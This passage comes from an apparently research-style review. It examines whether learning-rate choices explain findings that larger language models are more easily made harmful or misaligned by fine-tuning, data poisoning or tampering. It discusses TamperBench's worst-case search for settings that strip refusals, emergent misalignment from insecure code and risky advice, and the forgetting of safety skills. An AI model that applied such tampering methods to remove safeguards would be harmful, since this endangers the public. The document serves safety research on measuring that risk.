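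The larger model appears to have the same width as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Qwen lists as having a width of 4096 and 36 layers. NVIDIA's rounded figures imply that embeddings account for about 1 billion of the larger model's parameters. With Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, separate input and output embeddings would need 1.2 billion parameters at a width of 4096 and 2.5 billion at 8192. A width of 4096 is therefore consistent with NVIDIA's figures, and any other consistent width would hardly change the learning rate that the Qwen formula recommends.

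If the two models do have the same width, then width alone cannot explain a difference in susceptibility between them. Schreiber and Goldstein did not test the 8-billion-parameter model, but their other Qwen models are useful too, because their widths do not rise steadily with size. The last two columns of this table show what the two Thinking Machines rules would have recommended, not the rates that Schreiber and Goldstein used:

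| Model | Width | Average gap | LoRA rate from the width formula | Rate relative to the 4B model, by parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2560 | 0.00 | 4.91e-4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 2048 | 0.27 | 4.99e-4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4096 | 1.12 | 4.73e-4 | 0.13 |

If the experiments used the width formula, all three models trained at nearly the same learning rate. In theory, doubling a model's width in LoRA has at most the same effect as raising the rate by a factor of 1.4. After allowing for the formula's slightly lower rate for the largest model, going from the 30-billion-parameter model to the largest one would then be like raising the rate by a third. By the straight-line estimate from GPT-4o, this would add about 0.15 points to the gap. The observed gap was 0.85 points.

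If the learning rates followed the parameter-count rule, the largest Qwen model trained at about an eighth of the smallest one's rate and still became more misaligned. The true effect of size would then be larger than the table suggests. Under either rule, the extra width of Qwen3-235B is a poor explanation for its susceptibility.

The learning rate could still affect the two models differently through other parts of their architecture. Every layer adds its output to the vector that passes through the network, so small changes in Qwen3-235B's 94 layers can add up to more than the same changes in the 8-billion-parameter model's 36. Qwen3-235B also has 64 attention heads, twice as many as the smaller model. If the heads are the same size in both, one matrix in each attention layer sums over twice as many inputs, even though the hidden size is equal. Because each expert processes only some of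 the tokens, its gradients are also noisier than those of a layer that processes them all.

A mixture-of-experts design does not necessarily change the best learning rate by much, judging by the sweep that O'Neill and colleagues ran on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nobody has published a comparable sweep for Qwen3-235B. A sweep that measured both loss and performance on the alignment test would show whether that model's larger gap persists across a range of rates.

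### TamperBench and the worst case for each model

Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made each model most harmful instead of relying on heuristics. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had modified to resist harmful fine-tuning. They tried nine kinds of tampering, from training on harmless text to deliberate attacks. They ran 40 trials per model for every kind except one, which does not change the weights.

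A search program chose the settings for each trial, using the results of earlier trials to look for more harmful combinations. The ranges were the same for every model:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-3 |
| Training steps | six values from 16 to 1,024 |
| Learning-rate schedule | constant or cosine |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Batch size | 16 per device |

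After each trial, Hossain and colleagues measured the model's harmfulness with a score from 0 to 1, similar to the one Bowen and colleagues used, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They discarded trials in which accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value, then kept the most harmful remaining trial.

The limit on lost accuracy excludes models that fine-tuning has badly damaged. Without the limit, the most harmful full fine-tuning trial for Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%. The limit is less precise for weak models, because a model that starts at 25% may lose only 2.5 percentage points and sampling error on the 560 test questions is about 1.8 points. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the stricter limit may have lowered the measured harmfulness of some smaller models.

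With the 10% limit in place, the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among unmodified models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller searches, with 30 trials each, on two larger models:

| Comparison | 8-billion-parameter model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 and 70 billion, harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 |
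| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion, harmful LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3, 8 and 32 billion, another form of fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The larger models were at least about as easy to make harmful as the smaller ones, but these pairs do not establish a size trend. For harmful LoRA fine-tuning, the larger models were trained on 64 examples, while the main experiment used 1,350. If the smaller models' scores come from the main experiment, the larger models scored slightly higher with much less data and a shorter search. That would suggest they are more susceptible, but the datasets also differed in content.

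Some of the apparent trend among small models comes from differences in the quality of their answers. On average across the malicious forms of tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. With a separate learning rate for each model, tampering removed refusals about equally well, leaving refusal rates of 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. The size trend that Bowen and colleagues found could partly reflect the same difference in ability.

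### How a worst-case score can hide a difference in speed

A high score for every model shows that fine-tuning can make all of them harmful, not that they change equally fast. Suppose that two models start with a harmfulness score of 0 and approach a maximum of 0.90. One covers half of the remaining distance every 20 steps and the other every 100:

| Training steps (invented scores) | Fast model | Slow model |
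|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A search that allows 1,024 steps gives both models a score of 0.90, even though one is five times as fast. Searching over learning rates can also hide this difference by selecting a higher rate for the slower model. Each model receives whatever treatment makes it most harmful, so the models no longer receive the same amount of treatment.

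Hossain and colleagues found signs of this compression when they weakened one form of the fine-tuning they used to test defenses. At full strength, every version of three 8-billion-parameter models scored at least 0.82. When they allowed at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, scores before they tuned the defenses ranged from 0.39 to 0.56. The models were all the same size, so the result does not show a trend with size, but it does show that weaker fine-tuning can leave differences in scores that full-strength fine-tuning hides.

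TamperBench therefore answers a different question from the one Bowen and colleagues asked. It gives strong evidence that small models are not safe from harmful fine-tuning, but it can't rule out that larger models learn harmful behavior from fewer examples or steps. Hossain and colleagues do not report the best learning rate for each model size, but their individual trials cover many combinations of learning rate and training length. Plotting harmfulness against both settings for each model would show whether larger models reach a given harmfulness score with less training, and whether the most harmful learning rate falls as model width increases.

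The shared search range might affect that analysis. Its upper limit, 1e-3, is also the rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA across nine models, judged by loss. If a small model's most harmful rate is above that limit, the search would underestimate the model's susceptibility at short training lengths. A best rate close to 1e-3 would be a reason to widen the range.

### An adjusted rate in poisoned pretraining

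In an experiment on pretraining, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, did publish the rule they used to set the learning rate. They trained models from scratch on text containing different shares of gibberish or unexpected French. The rate fell as the number of parameters N increased:

learning rate = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 · ln N

This gave learning rates of 6.27e-4 for the smallest model (135 million parameters) and 3.13e-4 for the largest (1.29 billion). Halder and colleagues then measured how much worse each poisoned model predicted ordinary text than a clean model of the same size. They found that larger models were more sensitive to poison even though they trained at lower rates.

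Training length also changed, from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest, about twice what the study's own formula prescribes at that size. Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity shifts during training, so the trend mixes the effects of model size and training length. They cut the learning rate by half from the smallest model to the largest, while the rule fitted by Bjorck and colleagues, if extrapolated to the smallest model, would cut it to about 37%. Relative to that rule, the largest model's rate was still about 1.4 times the smallest's. Halder and colleagues measured the general quality of the models' predictions, so backdoors or harmful answers may not show a similar trend.

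## Comparisons outside safety that changed once the learning rate was tuned

None of the safety experiments described so far ran the same comparison of model sizes both at a fixed learning rate and with a rate tuned for each model. Researchers have done more of this work on how much models forget during fine-tuning and on which variant of LoRA works best. Forgetting is the closer parallel to safety, because refusing harmful requests is one of the skills a model can lose.

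### Early studies disagreed about size and forgetting

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger models forget less. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers to recognize five kinds of object, then five others, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on the first five. The smallest transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5%, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. ResNets, an older design, showed the same trend between 14.0 and 62.6 million parameters.

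A fixed learning rate does not easily explain this result. For the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues tried four rates from 0.001 to 0.01 on every transformer and six from 0.0001 to 0.008 on every ResNet, then compared the best trade-offs each model could reach. The benefit of size depended on pretraining, since larger ResNets trained from scratch forgot roughly as much as smaller ones. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also reports less forgetting in wider networks. For language models, however, Ramasesh and colleagues ran only a preliminary test. They did not sweep learning rates, but used each model's rate from the end of pretraining, divided by 32 to account for smaller batches.

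A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite. They trained four BLOOMZ language models on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, all at a learning rate of 2e-5. After each task they tested the models' general knowledge with four-option questions, on which guessing scores 25%. They defined forgetting as the average percentage fall from the starting score. The last column is a calculation from their results:

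| Parameters | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Reported forgetting | Forgetting if the score fell to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 24.4% |

Every model's final score was close to chance. The smallest model had started barely above chance, so its score had almost no room to fall. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest this as an explanation for the trend.

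Their reading comprehension results are easier to compare. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, and the largest model's fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. These questions also have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest model lost 81% of its advantage over guessing and the largest lost 66%, so the largest model forgot less by this measure.

The fixed rate could have affected these results too. BLOOMZ widths rise from 1536 to 4096 across the four models, so in theory an aligned step could change layer outputs up to 2.7 times as much in the largest model as in the smallest. Luo and colleagues also halved the batch size for the smallest models by training them on half as many GPUs with the same number of examples per GPU. Under the square-root rule, this would strengthen those models' training by a factor of about 1.4 and offset part of the difference. The fixed rate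 probably still made the largest model forget more, so the reading comprehension result may understate that model's advantage.

### Sweeps across model sizes

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) later swept the learning rate on language models. In *RL's Razor*, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Their published grid for the 3-billion-parameter model has five learning rates from 1e-5 to 9e-5, four batch sizes from 16 to 128, two schedules, and one or two epochs, which gives 80 possible combinations. They plotted the best score on earlier skills against the score on the new task.

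The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes: high accuracy in chemistry came with substantial forgetting. This matches neither early study. Shenfeld and colleagues cite both as evidence that forgetting shrinks with size, although Luo and colleagues found that it grows. But as the width of these models increases from 2048 to 5120, the Thinking Machines formula for Qwen lowers the recommended rate by only about 7%. The result is therefore weak evidence about Llama, where the same formula would halve the rate over the same range.

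Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, then showed how much forgetting depends on the settings. They reran experiments from another study of forgetting, *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama models learn either MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, or IFEval, a test of following instructions. The earlier settings came from that study's released script. Joshi and colleagues compared them with lower rates and smaller batches, averaging over three seeds:

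| New task and model | Earlier rate and batch | Change in earlier skills | Lower rate and batch | Change in earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 1e-4, 128 | −24.0 points | 2e-5, 16 | −2.7 points |
| MMLU, 8 billion | 5e-5, 128 | −33.0 points | 1e-5, 16 | +0.6 points |
| IFEval, 1 billion | 1e-4, 128 | −20.8 points | 2e-5, 16 | −3.9 points |
| IFEval, 8 billion | 5e-5, 128 | −25.9 points | 5e-6, 32 | −1.6 points |

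Joshi and colleagues use these results to compare training methods, but the results also allow a comparison of model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model lost more points than the 1-billion-parameter model on both tasks at the earlier settings, but fewer on both at the lower settings. Some of the larger model's greater loss at the earlier settings comes from its higher starting scores. As a share of their starting scores, the two models' losses at those settings were about equal, at 59% and 55% for MMLU and 44% and 45% for IFEval. At the lower settings, the smaller model still lost a larger share.

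Adjusting the learning rate for width would not have prevented the reversal. In both MMLU comparisons, the larger model trained at half the smaller one's rate, close to the factor of 1.7 that the formula gives for their widths. The result reversed when the overall level of the rates changed, even though the ratio between them stayed the same. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

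The 8-billion-parameter model's gain on the new task, MMLU, rose from 9.3 to 12.1 points under the weaker treatment. If the square-root rule for batch size held exactly, the new settings would make the treatment only 1.8 times weaker, because the smaller batch offsets much of the fivefold cut in the learning rate. This is close to the ratio of 1.7 estimated for the two Llama 3 sizes in the data-poisoning study by Bowen and colleagues. But the rule often overstates the effect of batch size in fine-tuning, so the real reduction was probably larger.

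### A threshold for collapse

Joshi and colleagues also ran their own sweep on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and three batch sizes. They measured nine kinds of earlier skill, including two safety tests. Higher rates improved performance on the new task up to a point, but beyond a certain rate earlier skills collapsed. They call an average loss of more than 12 points catastrophic.

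This is hard to detect from the score on the new task. On chemistry and tool use, some learning rates that came within 3 points of the best new-task score caused catastrophic forgetting. In a separate comparison on tool use, a rate of 5e-5 with a batch size of 64 beat a rate of 1e-5 with a batch size of 16 by only 1.0 point on the new task, but left scores on earlier skills 9.3 points lower. A safety experiment that checks only whether every model has learned the training task could therefore compare one model below the threshold with another above it.

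The measured damage also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require writing an answer, such as coding or responding safely to a harmful prompt, fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 to 8. Luo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for all their tests of general ability, so they may have missed much of the damage.

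A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern when the experiment was repeated, with severe forgetting at some learning rates and very little at others. The table compares the two sizes, each at the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and change in earlier skills. The batch size was 16 in every case. The last two columns show the changes on two tests, one of refusing harmful prompts and one of resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

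| New task | Parameters | Rate | New task | Earlier skills, average | Refusal test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 7 billion | 3e-5 | +34.6 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Chemistry | 14 billion | 3e-5 | +26.5 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −7.9 |
| Tool use | 7 billion | 2e-5 | +28.5 | −2.8 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Tool use | 14 billion | 2e-5 | +7.6 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −6.2 |
| Bar exam | 7 billion | 5e-5 | +23.3 | −9.9 | −12.0 | −10.9 |
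| Bar exam | 14 billion | 4e-5 | +19.9 | −5.3 | −6.4 | −17.7 |

The selected rates are nearly the same for both sizes, as the width formula for Qwen predicts, although the grid is too coarse to confirm the formula. Even with tuned rates, the effect of size depends on the measure. The larger model kept more of its earlier skills on average and did at least as well on the refusal test, but it lost more points on the jailbreak test in all three cases. It started that test at 32.8%, compared with 21.5% for the smaller model, so it had more points to lose. The selection rule also gives credit for retention, so it tends to pick settings that hide any difference in how easily the models forget.

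A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting but also limit how much a model learns. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about fictional authors, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Standard fine-tuning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on these facts from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its performance on earlier skills fell by an average of 9.6 points. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model showed a similar trade-off.

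Prashant and colleagues got around it by changing the rate during training. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions and for small steps, forgetting per step of plain gradient descent has an upper bound roughly proportional to

learning rate × √(training loss)

so they lowered the rate when the loss was high and raised it as the loss fell. The Qwen3 model then reached 83.3% on the new facts with no average loss of earlier skills. The bound also suggests another possible bias in size comparisons. If a small model starts with a higher loss on the fine-tuning data, the same rate allows more forgetting per step, which would work against the width effect. The bound's constants may also change with size, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

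### Why longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Some researchers thought that forgetting depended mainly on how well a model had learned the new data. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA at six ranks. Forgetting had a nearly linear relationship with fine-tuning loss, regardless of rank, and Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters could avoid forgetting.

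Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. Among runs with the same training loss, those with higher rates had lost more general ability and changed more internally.

Their explanation is that doubling a step roughly doubles the internal change but, because of the shape of the loss, less than doubles the improvement in loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.010 and causes one unit of change, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.016 and causes two units. Lowering the loss by 0.16 then takes 16 small steps, which cause 16 units of change, or 10 large steps, which cause 20.

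How quickly the benefit of a larger step runs out depends on the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves upward around the current weights. For a single weight w at a distance from its best value of zero, a simple loss with sharpness s is ½sw². Its gradient is sw, so a step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate η gives

w ← (1 − ηs) · w

If the learning rate η times the sharpness s is below 2, the weight moves closer to zero over time, but if it is above 2, the weight overshoots by more at every step. Training is therefore unstable where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Sharpness often drifts toward this limit during training, and lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so training can settle in sharper regions. Adam rescales its steps, which changes the limit, but the same idea may apply.

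This could explain catastrophic overtraining (Springer and colleagues, 2025), in which a model with more pretraining can be better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Rofin and colleagues tested saved versions of several models from different points in pretraining. They estimated sharpness by making tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Later versions were sharper, and fine-tuning them at the same high learning rate for 500 steps caused more forgetting. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose quickly when its developers lowered the rate, and forgetting jumped at the same point.

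Because of this timing, Rofin and colleagues blamed the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens, but their direct test did not confirm this explanation. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling over the second half. Sharpness developed similarly in both runs and fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result. The evidence linking later checkpoints to greater forgetting is stronger than the evidence that the falling rate causes it.

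Limited capacity is another possible cause. Marek (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and Spanish text and then improved their Spanish. A model with spare capacity could improve without getting worse at English, but one close to its limit lost some English even when Marek also trained it on its own text to prevent forgetting. A low learning rate helped when capacity was not the limit, but it required many more steps.

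Either cause could bias a comparison against small models, because developers often train every size in a family on similar amounts of text. Meta trained the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens each, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller and 210 for the larger. If that leaves the smaller model sharper or closer to its capacity, the same fine-tuning learning rate could damage it more, which would hide part of a real increase in susceptibility with size. In an experiment on persistence, the small model could lose a planted behavior sooner, making the large one look more persistent than it was.

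The bias could also go the other way. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower learning rates, and if low rates cause sharpness, larger models may be sharper. Rofin and colleagues compared checkpoints of individual models, not different sizes within a family, so they did not test which effect is stronger. Measuring each model's sharpness before fine-tuning would help, but a formula based on width alone cannot correct for it.

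### LoRA variants with tuned settings

Researchers have proposed many changes to LoRA, often with evidence that they beat the original. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues retested nine variants against ordinary LoRA on mathematics, common-sense reasoning, coding and instruction following. They tuned the learning rate, batch size, rank and training length for each method. The methods' best results were within 1 to 2% of one another.

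The variants worked best at different learning rates. Lee and colleagues attribute this to differences in sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. A shared learning rate therefore favors some methods over others, and it would also favor some model sizes if they start from regions of different sharpness.

Tuning the learning rate alone may not be enough for a fair comparison. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, examined two LoRA variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA. The inventors of both reported improvements, although PiSSA starts from the strongest directions in a model's weight matrices and MiLoRA from the weakest. Lee and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100,000 mathematics examples, testing learning rates from 1e-5 to 3e-3 at every batch size.

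PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, the same batch sizes their original papers used. Ordinary LoRA had the best result overall. Batch size alone could change accuracy by more than 10%, even with the learning rate tuned each time. Larger batches also meant fewer steps in the main experiments, which explains some of the effect, but batch size still mattered when Lee and Lee held the number of steps constant.

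They found that the best batch size changed with the amount of data but was similar for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so using one batch size for both models is unlikely to distort their comparison much. The larger model is only 1.25 times as wide, so the result may not hold for models that differ more in width.

### How far these cases apply to safety claims

These examples show that unsuitable training settings are a common source of error, even in widely studied comparisons. They cannot show how often the error occurs, because researchers are more likely to retest a surprising claim and to publish when the retest overturns it. In LoRA papers, the inventors of a new method also have a reason to tune it more carefully than its competitors, a bias mostly absent from size comparisons.

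Some differences remained after tuning. On the bar exam task, Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that trains a model on its own answers, choosing settings separately for each. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 9.9 points on earlier skills with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.4 with the other method, and it also learned more with the other method. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning still gave better results on MMLU than the best ordinary fine-tuning run they reported.

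Whether a poorly tuned rate could explain a difference also depends on the size of the difference. A gap of 1 or 2% between LoRA variants can easily come from a slightly unsuitable rate. The slope that Bowen and colleagues found for harmful answers corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 between the two Llama 3 sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it would take a larger error in the rate to produce that. Training settings can have effects this large, since changing the rate and batch size in the Llama experiments on forgetting shifted earlier skills by more than 30 points. But that change in settings was larger than the mismatch estimated for the data-poisoning study.

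Findings about forgetting are most relevant to experiments in which fine-tuning weakens refusals. They are less informative about backdoors and other new behaviors, which a model has to learn. A learning rate low enough to preserve existing skills may also prevent much of that learning, as it did with the facts about fictional authors. A learning-rate sweep on one kind of behavior therefore cannot establish how susceptibility to the other kind changes with model size.

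## What to hold equal when comparing models of different sizes

Training each model at its own learning rate makes a comparison fair only if researchers say what the rates are meant to equalize. They might aim for the same loss, the same change in behavior or the most harm that fine-tuning can cause. Researchers answer a different question with each aim, and the same experiments can support opposite conclusions depending on which they choose.

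In a privacy study, *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia language models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on student essays containing names, email addresses and other personal details. They tested how well several scores could distinguish details the models had trained on from similar details they had not seen. At each of three shared learning rates (1e-5, 5e-5 and 1e-4), the 1-billion-parameter model memorized the most. But when the two smaller models were trained at 1e-4 and the largest at 1e-5, the largest memorized less than the smallest. They conclude that any claim about scale has to state the learning rate and the rule for stopping training.

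The table lists the main options for what to hold equal. The last column gives the number of training runs for four model sizes, not including repeats with other random seeds.

| Held equal | Question it answers | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in the configuration file | What happens to users who keep one rate for every model? | 4 |
| Learning rate adjusted for width | Does a trend remain after correcting for the predicted effect of width? | 4, plus any runs needed to fit the rule |
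| Loss-optimal learning rate for each model | What happens to users who tune each model for their task? | 20, with five rates per size |
| Training loss or task skill | How harmful is each model once it has learned the data equally well? | 4, with tests throughout each run |
| Change in the model's answers | How harmful are models whose answers have changed equally? | 4, with tests throughout each run |
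| Freedom to search for the worst settings | How harmful can a determined attacker make each model? | 160, with 40 trials per size |

### Equal or adjusted learning rates

A shared learning rate needs the fewest runs and reflects what happens when people copy one configuration file from model to model. It is less representative of users who keep a tool's default, because some tools set a different default for each model. The comparison is also misleading when the rate is too high for some of the models. At the highest LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B's loss never fell below its original value, so a safety comparison at that rate would partly have measured damage to the model.

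If researchers adjust the learning rate for width, they can choose the rule before seeing any safety results, which leaves less room to pick rates that favor a conclusion. But the rule may be wrong. Pythia's width grows fourfold, from 512 at 70 million parameters to 2048 at 1 billion, so the steepest rule that theory suggests would cut the learning rate fourfold. The adjusted comparison in *TRAP* cut it tenfold. The largest model may have memorized less only because the cut was too large. Training it at 2.5e-5, a fourfold cut, would have tested this.

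A careful user would tune each model for the lowest loss, but loss can barely change across learning rates that change a safety measure substantially. In the sweeps by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, held-out loss rose only gently with the learning rate up to 2e-4. On the essays, one memorization score rose from near 0 (chance) at the lowest rate, 1e-5, to about 0.5 at the highest, 5e-4, where 1 means perfect separation. Choosing rates by held-out loss would have favored the lowest ones, where that score was close to chance. A comparison at loss-optimal rates could therefore find no size trend because there is little harm to measure at any size.

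### Equal loss or task skill

Researchers can also train every model to the same training loss and compare harm at that point. This controls for differences in training speed, whatever their cause, and takes one run per size if they save checkpoints.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026) provides the best evidence for this standard. A team from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Meta fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. They varied the learning-rate schedule, using smooth declines, declines with restarts, and repeated rises and falls, with peak rates of 1e-5 and 3e-5. Judge models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100.

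| Questions | Correlation of loss with alignment | Correlation of loss with harmlessness | Largest exceptions (alignment, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 on harmful topics | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.5 and 2.1 points |
| 200 general | 0.51 | 0.51 | 4.1 and 4.1 points |

The positive correlations mean that runs with lower training loss tended to have worse safety scores. The last column gives the biggest score differences among the exceptions, which are pairs of runs where the one with lower loss also had the better score. These differences were as large as 19 points, which the team attributes mostly to the small sample of 24 questions per test.

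Loss alone therefore predicts a run's misalignment fairly well, even if the schedule is unknown. If the same relationship held at every model size, matching on loss would remove most of the distortion from a fixed learning rate. But the schedule experiment covers one model and peak rates only a factor of three apart, so it can't show that matching on loss makes it fair to compare a small model with a large one.

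Comparing models at the same loss can mislead because large models usually start at a lower loss. Suppose fine-tuning takes a small model's loss from 1.9 to 1.2 and a large model's from 1.5 to 1.0. When both are at 1.4, the small model has completed 71% of its fall and the large one only 20%, so the large model would look resistant because it had barely trained. Comparing them after an equal fall of 0.4 would put the small model at 57% and the large one at 80%, which reverses the bias. Comparing them at equal percentages requires a final loss for each model, which depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. Plotting each model's harm against its loss over the whole run is safer than picking a single matching point.

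Some of the learning rate's effect may also remain at equal loss. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss on 200 medical cases and found more memorization at higher rates. Even when every run's training loss was close to zero, one memorization score differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest rates. The difference was about 0.1 or less on another score, which compares each model with a reference model trained at the same rate on other data. Rofin and colleagues found a similar pattern for forgetting. So the June 2026 result may hold for broad misalignment over a narrow range of rates but not for other behaviors or wider ranges.

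Task skill is a worse quantity to match than loss because it can reach its maximum before any harm appears. This happened with DeepSeek-V3.1 in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs. If models were matched on coding skill, DeepSeek-V3.1 could count as either unaffected or the most susceptible in the study, depending on the checkpoint. Skill is a better guide to behaviors closer to the training task. Progress on insecure coding had an average correlation of 0.62 with the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only 0.07 with broad misalignment.

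### Equal change in the model's answers

Another option is to stop each model when its answers have moved equally far from those of the original. The usual measure is KL divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability p₀(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability p(y), then

KL = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

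Shenfeld and colleagues provide the main support for this choice. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. Equalizing the relative change in the weights is therefore a poor substitute, although the theory of width might seem to support it.

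Matching on KL divergence can still mislead if the models behave differently before fine-tuning. Suppose a small model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and a large one 99% of the time. Fine-tuning that lowers the small model's refusal rate to 50% produces a divergence of 0.37. The same divergence would lower the large model's rate only to about 66%. The large model would look more robust, even though the two models differ in this calculation only in their initial refusal rates.

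The measure held equal can also be too closely tied to the outcome. If divergence almost determines how much safety training a model forgets, two models with equal divergence will show nearly equal forgetting, even if one reached that divergence in a tenth of the steps.

KL divergence also depends on how it is measured. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports divergences at the first token of a reply for models trained by two methods. They averaged 1.35 and 2.44 when the researchers cut off the beginning of long prompts, but 1.02 and 2.01 when they cut off the end. Researchers who match models on KL divergence need to use the same prompts, shorten them the same way and measure at the same token positions for every model size.

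### Is a stronger response to each step an artifact?

Even with a perfect way to match treatments, researchers would still disagree about whether to match them. Suppose a large model learns harmful behavior faster than a small one at a fixed learning rate, but only because each step changes the large model more.

Some researchers would call a difference in susceptibility at a fixed learning rate an artifact to remove, because the effect of a learning rate depends on how the developer parameterized the network. For example, a weight of 0.02 in a layer with a multiplier of 1 gives exactly the same output as a weight of 0.01 with a multiplier of 2. But Adam moves either weight by about the learning rate, so a step changes the output twice as much in the second version. The same model would then have two different values of "susceptibility". On this view, a quantity that changes when a developer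 rewrites the weights in an equivalent form cannot describe anything the model has learned.

The opposing argument is that adjusting the learning rate for model size would hide a real risk. Larger models are wider, which makes each training step have a larger effect, so people who fine-tune them at a familiar learning rate end up with a more harmful model. On this view, the stronger response to each step is a mediator, meaning a factor through which size acts, rather than a confound. People also download the weights as the developer released them, not an equivalent version that responds less to each step.

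Both arguments can be correct about the same experiment, because they support different claims.

If the claim is about common practice, the mediator argument is the better one, provided that people do use one learning rate for every size. If most of them use a formula that lowers the rate for larger models, a fixed-rate experiment describes something few people do. The right comparison uses the rates people actually choose, even if those rates are badly tuned.

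The dispute matters little if the attacker is determined. Raising the learning rate requires no extra resources, so an attacker whose small model responds weakly can train it at a higher rate. Examples, computing time and repeated attempts do require resources, so the useful comparison is the most harm an attacker can cause within a stated budget for each, using any learning rate. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, comes close to this, although a search with a large budget can give the same score to a model that learns quickly and one that learns slowly.

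The argument that differences between model sizes are an artifact of a fixed learning rate is strongest for claims about a property of the model. Such a claim should still hold if the weights are rewritten in a way that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Testing it therefore requires comparing models at equal loss or equal change in answers or, better still, measuring each model's full response to a range of learning rates.

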